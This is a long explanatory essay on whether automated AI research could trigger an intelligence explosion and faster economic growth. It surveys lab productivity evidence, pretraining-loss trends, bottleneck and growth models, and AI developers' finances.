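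Anson Ho and Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the way to make progress is to run trials. Cunningham and colleagues sketch one in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The table suggests that doubling is too small a change to ask about, because the predicted gains from doubling labour range from 33 to 46 percent, a difference few managers could judge. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the cases much better.

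### Algorithms that need scale

A limited supply of chips could also slow progress because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and nearly 100-fold.

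Cunningham and colleagues accept this finding and illustrate an extreme version of it with the equation C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling the algorithms alone leaves it at 10,000, doubling the compute alone raises it to 20,000, and doubling both raises it to 40,000. If this equation held, automated researchers at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would develop better algorithms that the laboratory could not exploit.

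The finding also weakens the estimates of the returns to research, r. Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1 is based on efficiency tripling each year. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year instead, r would be about 0.83, and at 1.5-fold it would be about 0.37. Neither figure quite fits a laboratory whose stock of chips has stopped growing, since it would still operate at a very large scale.

The record may instead reflect what researchers chose to look for. They expected much more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale and little reason to look for others. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of algorithms and find more than the record suggests. Nobody has yet been able to try this at the frontier.

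### Data and training time

Much of what economists count as algorithmic progress may be better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took one published language-model recipe and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. They report that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, compared with 1.24-fold a year from the recipes alone.

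These were small models, trained with at most 10^19 operations and tested on fairly easy questions. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, better recipes would matter more for frontier models than they did for these.

Data limits the loop only if AI cannot help make more of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a projection that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. In mathematics and coding, AI laboratories have got round these problems by letting models attempt problems, checking the answers automatically and training on the results. The same method suits AI research, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. It mostly doesn't suit biology,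 where checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment with noisy results.

A shortage of data would therefore do more to confine an explosion to AI research than to prevent one. This is one reason to doubt that superintelligence in every domain would follow soon after automated AI research. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the AI industry once stood out for seeking general intelligence but has since converged on the narrower pursuit of coding and AI research.

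Training time is harder to assess because there is almost no direct evidence. A frontier training run can last three months or more. As the earlier discussion of generation times explained, a minimum delay rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. Laboratories can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly training a finished model further instead of starting again, as long as further training still improves it.

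### When AI runs out of easy improvements

Adding more agents may not help if they have already found everything they can find. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best arguments against acceleration, and say that an "apple-picking" model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026) makes it precise. In the model, AI agents quickly and cheaply pick the apples on a tree's low branches, but even a very large number of agents can't reach the higher ones. The NanoGPT experiments described earlier followed this pattern.

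But the improvements can produce a better model, which may find further improvements, and the loop's course depends on how large those are. Suppose today's agents can find changes that cut training costs by 30 percent, but no more. Using the slope from the previous section, that saving is worth about 2.3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a model 2.3 points better can find another 30 percent, the loop continues. If each batch of improvements is instead a fifth smaller than the last in proportional terms, the total gain in efficiency levels off at about sixfold.

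Historical estimates of r are of little help in judging this danger. Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But those values describe human researchers, who kept finding ways to make harder advances. Only the laboratories are well placed to measure whether agents can do the same.

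### What the staff report

How much faster people think they work is the easiest thing to measure. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, by Joel Becker, found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Anthropic's researchers put theirs at about fourfold in the spring. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that informal reports from Anthropic's staff had reached about twelvefold by autumn. Different people answered different questions, so the numbers don't form a proper series, though the upward direction is clear.

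People are not very good at judging their own speed, so records of their output are a useful check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer. This does not mean that engineers are eight times as productive, because when code takes almost no effort to produce, they also produce code that was not worth writing before. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions the rise still implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

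Favaro and Clark also tested research judgement, which many people expect to be the last thing AI takes over. They compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the models released in 2025. Anthropic also reports that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

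The share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to internal coding inference rose 100-fold, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The rise is decent evidence that AI labour has become valuable, since the company would be unlikely to move so much compute to agents its managers thought were useless. But it measures the resources used for research, so it doesn't directly show how much research they produced.

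### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR published the most direct evidence on output on 5 November 2026, after several months of privileged access to Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, summarises two findings. She reports that Anthropic's capabilities, measured on the company's internal version of the Epoch index, progressed about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. She adds that AI is probably the main reason progress is continuing at the faster pace.

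If that is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra's argument starts from the two sources of capability growth, better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit per year, and the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms originally contributed two thirds of the total, algorithmic progress has to increase 2.5-fold. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

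New algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, research output rises with the square root of labour, so a twofold to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up ideas faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. That is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and the match could be a coincidence.

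In the table above, when σ is 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort, because compute is the bottleneck. If AI labour alone actually tripled the rate of algorithmic progress, that would be evidence that the bottleneck is milder than this, at least for now.

Outsiders can't check the most important step, because METR redacted its reasons for crediting AI, along with most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative. A change in training could instead explain the faster improvement. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. That speedup came with reasoning models, which laboratories train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts) to work through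 a problem before answering. Anthropic's models show one similar break, in late 2025, which may have come from scaling up the same technique a year later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of that account. Progress on three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, followed a straight line throughout. The second half is more speculative, and METR's investigators had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not. But one doubling at each company, with steady progress before and after it, looks more like a single step than a self-reinforcing process.

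### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of measurement on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, even though this would help competitors see where it stood. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the usual measure of how well a model predicts, and it is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the text that comes next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that laboratories should track how well their models predict because most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data.

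The record covers 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, each year of progress now raises the probability that models assign to the correct next piece of code by about 17 percent on average, compared with about 2 percent before.

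The sevenfold figure is high in large part because progress in the earlier period was so slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but was hardly better at prediction. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (2026) concludes that several large improvements could follow quickly without much help from AI, because OpenAI had solved the problems that kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years and had plenty of unused compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research.

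Averaging over the whole period makes this explanation more plausible. Loss fell by about 0.18 over three years at the slow rate and nine months at the fast rate, or 0.05 a year, which is only about twice the slow rate. The measurements may also be flawed, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces and tested them on a fairly small sample. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact.

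Loss also misses much of the improvement in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on the Epoch index, as seems likely, an ordinary increase in training compute would have had to be about 30-fold to produce the same gain. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) finds that among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the open-weight frontier.

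The reverse mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models broke sharply from its trend but two broad indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have a hypothesis to explain the gap, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

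Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that loss is useful in research, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development.

Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Lorica reports that Anthropic objected that a laboratory held at such a level would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Research could then speed up while the loss stayed the same.

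### Growing inputs

Faster progress alone does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because the inputs to research have also been growing. Suppose r is 1, and a company that used to triple its research effort every year starts to increase it ninefold. Its algorithms will eventually improve ninefold a year too, which doubles their growth rate without any feedback from AI. When the company goes back to tripling its effort, progress returns to its old pace.

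OpenAI's 100-fold shift of compute towards coding agents is partly an input of this kind. Some of its effect comes from better agents, which are part of the loop. The rest comes from giving the agents more chips, and a company can move chips out of other research only once.

Even if AI is responsible for the speed-up, the loop may still depend on outside help. Let f be the product r × ε × c from the previous section, which measures the strength of the loop. Research effort grows because the company adds people and chips, at some rate g, and because better algorithms make AI more useful. If algorithms improve at rate x, effort grows at g + εcx. At a steady pace, x = r(g + εcx), and solving for x gives

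x = rg / (1 − f)

Without help from AI, the pace of algorithmic progress would be rg. The loop multiplies that pace by 1/(1 − f), where f is the loop's strength. A strength of one half doubles the pace, two thirds triples it, and nine tenths makes it ten times as fast. Because f is below 1 in each case, progress would slow down if the company stopped adding people and chips.

These numbers are close to the available estimates. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported implies an f of about 0.56, which would make progress about 2.3 times as fast. Cotra's estimate that algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to an f between 0.6 and 0.67. Both figures ignore the growth of training compute, which also makes the agents better. METR's finding that the pace has doubled is therefore what we would expect from a strong loop that has not reached the threshold,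 but an explosion might look the same in its first year.

Telling the two apart would require checking whether the pace keeps rising while the numbers of people and chips grow no faster than before. The laboratories could help by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. So far, the only public data on AI labour come from OpenAI's statement about its growth. A company could also hold one research group's chips and headcount fixed, give the group each new model as it arrives, and see whether its results speed up.

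### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of an acceleration vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR asked panels of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) whether growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. If Anthropic's pace has already doubled, both figures look low, although the question was not about a single company.

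In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In a simple model that Kwa published in February, AI research is 99 percent automated around 2032. Cotra warns that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.

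Clark's 60 percent and the superforecasters' 8 percent conflict less than they appear to, because an AI system could build its successor without help and still take as long as people do now, and the successor might be only slightly better.

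## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

AI can improve itself without adding much to a country's output. Output rises only if AI also does some of the work of producing goods and services, or makes discoveries that other industries can use. Even economists who stress the obstacles think growth could eventually speed up a great deal. They disagree with the optimists mainly about how long that would take, which depends on the tasks AI can't yet do.

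### Turning labour into capital

A country can turn part of this year's output into machines for next year, but it can't turn output into workers. Aghion, Jones and Jones built their analysis on this difference in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When machines take over a task from people, the limit on how much of it gets done changes from the size of the labour force to the stock of capital, which grows with output.

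They start from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Suppose the level of technology grows at a rate g and machines do a share α of tasks. Output per person then grows at g/(1−α) in the long run, because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. If g is 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2 percent when they do half and 10 percent when they do nine tenths.

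When machines do everything, the equation becomes Y = AK. Output then grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where s is the share of output that the country invests and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose s is 20 percent, δ is 5 percent and g is still 1 percent. If a dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 4 percent a year. If technology improves until the same machines produce $1.60, the economy grows by 28 percent a year. Growth keeps accelerating as long as technology improves at a steady rate, but the growth rate is finite at every date.

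Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy in which people still make all the goods but machines do all the research. New ideas then arrive at the rate K × A^φ, where φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Growth becomes infinite in finite time if φ is above zero, but that is a demanding condition. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value of −2, taken from earlier measurements of research productivity. At that value, ideas get harder to find so quickly that automating research alone would not make growth explode.

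### Four sectors and two loops

Davidson and colleagues get a more explosive result because they treat AI research separately from other research. Their model has four sectors. One produces final output, meaning the goods and services people buy. The other three each study one area: AI software, chip quality, or technology in general.

Two feedback loops connect the sectors. In the technological loop, better software and better chips provide more AI labour, which does more research on software and chips. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, and higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research:

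fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one sector: fY in final output, fS in software research, fH in chip research (H for hardware) and fA in general research. Each β measures how quickly research in that field gets harder, so 1/β is the field's returns to research, called r in earlier sections. The β in the one-line model at the start also included AI's help with research, but here the f's capture that help. α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is labour's share.

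Take βS = 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6. Suppose AI does 20 percent of the tasks in every sector, and the supply of AI labour rises by 10 percent. Total labour effort in each sector then rises by about 2 percent (20 percent of 10 percent). Dividing this by each β gives the eventual gain in each technology, which is 2 percent for software, 10 percent for chips and 0.65 percent for general technology.

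Final output rises by 2 percent from the extra labour, once the stock of machines has caught up. It rises by another 1.1 percent from better general technology. (This is 0.65 divided by 0.6, because the extra output also pays for more machines.)

The supply of AI labour depends on the number of chips, their quality and the software that runs on them. If spending on chips keeps pace with output, the gains add up to about 15 percent (2 + 10 + 2 + 1.1). A 10 percent increase in AI labour has then led to a further increase of about 15 percent, so growth accelerates.

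With these values, the coefficients on the four f's are 1, 1, 5 and 0.54, which sum to about 7.5. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, that share has to exceed 1/7.5, or about 13 percent.

| Where AI does part of the work | Share of tasks at which growth starts to accelerate |
|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100% only reaches the threshold |
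| Final production alone | 100% only reaches the threshold |
| General research alone | Never |

These low thresholds depend heavily on chip research, which contributes two thirds of the total. Its coefficient of 5 reflects a long period in which chips improved much faster than research effort grew. If the returns to chip research fell to those of software research, the total would be about 3.5, and AI would have to do 28 percent of the tasks in every sector.

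The simple condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so plentiful AI labour can always partly make up for scarce human labour. On that assumption, a chip company could use its accounts to estimate its own fH as AI's share of its spending on research labour.

### An explosion in six years

In a simulation Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI progress, growth becomes singular within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors. With the values above, the left side of the condition would be about 1.33. If the other shares stayed at 5 percent, AI would need to do only about two thirds of software research to reach the threshold.

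An explosion in AI would not necessarily show up in GDP. By the same arithmetic, if AI did 17 percent of software and chip research but none of the work in the other two sectors, AI would improve explosively while output stayed on its old path. Even if AI did 5 percent of the work in those sectors, a hundredfold rise in AI labour would eventually raise output by only about 42 percent, and a tenfold rise in output would require about ten trillion times as much AI labour. In practice, GDP would probably not explode unless AI took over far more than 5 percent of production, and physical limits might intervene first.

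The condition also doesn't determine when an explosion would happen. Suppose that each 1 percent increase in some quantity raises its growth rate by 0.1 percent, so growth is just above the threshold. The quantity becomes infinite after 500 years if it starts out growing at 2 percent a year, and after 10 years if it starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year. Algorithmic efficiency has recently been growing a little faster than 100 percent a year on that measure, which helps to explain how a growth model centred on software can explode within a few years. But the condition leaves out the time needed to build a chip factory or train a new AI model.

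### Weak links

If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, an economy can automate most of its work and still grow slowly. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The machines eventually do nearly everything, but growth settles at about 2 percent a year, and capital earns only about a third of all income. This is the Baumol effect again. Automated goods become so cheap that most spending goes to the few things that still need human labour, and growth therefore depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

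Economists call these tasks weak links, or bottlenecks. A related model of production is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computers as the main example. An ordinary desktop has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

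Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of spending that those tasks account for today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Cognitive labour might be a third, if it earns half of what workers are paid. The table also shows the effect of making everything free except the last 5 percent.

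| Tasks that become free | Share of spending | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but the last 5% | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones makes a similar calculation with different assumptions in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of the essay. According to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on Conversable Economist, the blog of the journal's managing editor, Jones assumes that AI replaces all cognitive labour and that this labour accounts for half of all inputs. Output again rises by 19 percent.

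The size of the gain depends strongly on σ, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and test values from 0.1 to 0.5. They also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour as a whole, but these broad categories may not substitute for each other the way individual tasks do.

The 19 percent figure is also low because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they instead took up the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent with σ at 0.3. Once investors had built enough machines to match, output would be about 2.7 times its original level. But retraining every programmer as an electrician or a nurse would take years, and many would be worse at the new job. The 19 percent figure is therefore best read as the immediate effect, and the factor of 2.7 as a generous estimate of the long-run effect. Jones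 and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up for a model in which automation continues.

### A slow explosion

To study past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took them over. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at their actual pace, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

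Their model of the future also contains a feedback loop in which automation raises output, which pays for research, which leads to better machines and more automation. They run the model with two sets of assumptions.

In the first, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 income per person is 13 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

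In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In a May 2026 talk with the same title as the essay, Jones showed a newer run in which growth in this scenario reaches 13 percent. The Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, places the 13 percent growth in 2040.

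Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback by a number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the historical one. Growth in the historical scenario still reaches 19 percent a year eventually, but only after a very long transition. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9 percent. These weak links mostly delay the acceleration. They prevent an explosion only if some tasks can never be automated or the feedback is too weak.

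Observed growth would be a poor guide to whether growth will later explode or slow. In the historical scenario, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one that never automates the last 3 percent of its tasks. Growth in the two economies is indistinguishable for 75 years, then explodes in the first and falls to about half a percent a year in the second.

The historical estimates are also fragile, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge by calling their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement." If businesses actually automated tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

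American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the internet. Conversable Economist concludes from this that AI will probably have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. Each of these inventions may only have kept growth from falling, and AI may do the same. But none of them could do nearly all cognitive work, so the record is weaker evidence about an AI that could.

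Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. An economy needs nearly all its links to be strong before growth takes off, but someone who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Weak links limit growth only while people have to do them. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough, and the weak-link model can explain why. When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, the same workers can concentrate on the other half. If σ is 0.3 and machine output is plentiful, total output eventually rises 2.7-fold, as in the case of the displaced cognitive workers.

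Growth therefore depends on how fast the set of human tasks shrinks. With σ at 0.3, each percentage point of shrinkage per year adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth. In Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, the set shrinks by 1.7 percent a year, which contributes about 2.4 points. Automation alone would produce growth of about 10 percent a year if the set halved every ten years, and about 22 percent if it halved every five. For growth to keep accelerating, the set would have to shrink at a rising rate.

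The same race occurs within AI research, where Tadepalli finds that human-only tasks eventually determine the pace of overall progress if they disappear too slowly. But research at an AI laboratory is done largely on computers, while a national economy also includes care homes, building sites and kindergartens. This is a strong reason to expect AI research to accelerate well before GDP.

Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that Jones and Tonetti's model omits much of what might make AI different. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but real companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. The model has no separate category for ideas about AI, so AI can't improve itself separately from the rest of the economy. It also has no digital workers, whose number could grow with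 investment and relieve the shortage of human labour.

These are reasonable criticisms, but as Coey acknowledges, it is much easier to suggest such additions than to build them into a working model. The first criticism might also matter less than it seems. If companies have always directed research at their most expensive bottlenecks, the historical rate of automation already reflects the results of that research.

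The Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes the pace of automation. The blogger predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and that economic growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Most of the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply. Much of the evidence comes from METR's time horizon and similar benchmarks of cognitive work, which the blogger expects to generalise to physical tasks. The argument most needs separate evidence on physical work, because AI can already do a great deal of cognitive work and the remaining bottlenecks are increasingly physical.

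Economists also disagree about what would happen if very capable AI did arrive. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts for forecasts and found that they disagreed mostly because they held different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they had different views about the pace of AI progress. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement.

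### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, explain why automating production matters more for growth than automating research alone. If machines can do all the work of production, they can also build more machines. In the simplest case, output is

Y = AK + BL

where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, K is the number of machines, and BL is what people produce. If people own a million machines, each can build one more a year, and all of them do nothing else, there will be two million after a year and about a billion after ten. Human labour no longer limits growth, so this happens even if technology stands still. If research also raises A, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

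Automating research does not guarantee faster growth. Growth may speed up if many automated researchers can work in parallel, but it may stay close to its old rate if each discovery has to wait for the one before it or for a slow experiment. This is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' model, in which fully automating final production is enough to sustain exponential growth but fully automating general research alone is not.

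A country might reach full automation even if AI progress is slow. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do all human work at some price, however high, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. Suppose running such a machine costs as much as the wages of 25 people. If wages grew at 2 percent a year and the machine's cost stayed the same, it would become competitive after about 160 years. If its cost also halved every three years, it would take about 13. The timing of full automation therefore depends largely on the cost of machines.

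### Energy, land and rules

Even self-replicating machines need materials, energy and space. Trammell and Korinek model these limits as a fixed factor of production, which they call land. If nothing can adequately substitute for land, its fixed supply eventually stops growth. If other inputs can partly replace it, which Trammell and Korinek consider more likely for now, growth continues. Its rate is g/(1−α), as in Zeira's model, but α is now the combined share of all inputs that can accumulate.

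Natural resources currently earn less than 5 percent of income. If they earned exactly 5 percent and machines did all the work, capital's share of income, α, would be 0.95, compared with about a third today. Technological progress of 1 percent a year would then produce growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent now. Growth would stay at that rate, because land would prevent capital accumulation alone from accelerating it. If faster research doubled the pace of technological progress, the growth rate would also double.

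The ultimate limits on energy look distant at today's pace. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, it would take nearly 290 years to increase 5,000-fold. If it kept pace with an economy growing at 30 percent a year, it would take only about 32 years. A limit that Trammell and Korinek can reasonably ignore for the foreseeable future could therefore become important within a few decades if growth exploded. Long before then, the time needed to build power stations and factories might slow growth.

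Political and organisational limits may slow growth sooner. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after autonomous vehicles raced in the American desert in 2005. Part of the delay was technical, but a law that requires a human to do a task creates a weak link however good the machines are. In Jones and Tonetti's model, permanently reserving even a small share of essential tasks for people would eventually reduce growth to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be half a percent a year.

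## What a developer earns from a new model

AI research speeds up only if someone pays for the chips and the researchers, and the companies that pay expect the resulting models to earn the money back. An AI developer spends most of the money before the first sale, so its return depends on how long customers keep paying for the model.

### What a model costs

The training run that produces a leading model costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion, but developers spend far more on the experiments that lead up to it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses figures that Epoch AI compiled from company statements and press reports, which put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2025 at $8.3 billion, roughly double its 2024 spending, and Anthropic's at $4.1 billion, nearly triple. Each company's research compute cost more than ten times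 as much as the final training runs for the models it released that year.

Running finished models cost OpenAI another $8 billion in 2025, including $3.5 billion for users who pay nothing. Zhang and colleagues' calculations from these figures imply that OpenAI's revenue was about $11.6 billion, so its total compute spending exceeded revenue by nearly $5 billion, before salaries and other expenses.

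Anthropic's filing to go public allows a more recent comparison. The second-quarter figures below come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and the third-quarter figures come from the research company Sacra. The first-quarter figures follow by subtraction.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
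| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was still earning less than 70 cents per dollar of compute. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it bought $5 billion of short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The third-quarter loss also includes about $2 billion for matching charitable donations. Excluding such charges and stock awards, Anthropic had an operating margin of 11 percent, a figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

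The much larger losses that made headlines are weak evidence of whether the models are profitable. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025 to an accounting charge. Similarly, most of the $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 arose because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value.

None of these figures is the profit margin on a model. Sacra warns that Anthropic's compute total covers more than serving customers. A developer could therefore raise its profits for a while by running fewer experiments, but this would hurt its next model. It has less freedom to cut spending on chips. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

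### How much training is worth paying for

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out how much a company with no competitors should spend on training. Each customer in their model buys only if the AI reaches some minimum quality, so a better AI attracts more customers and commands a higher price. The company's profit is

p × t − (6nd + 2nt)/E

where t is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that it sells, p is the price per token, n is the number of parameters in the AI, d is the number of tokens in its training text, and E is the number of computing operations that a dollar buys. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running the finished AI takes about two for each token sold. If the company doubles both n and d, training costs four times as much, but quality rises by only about 23 percent.

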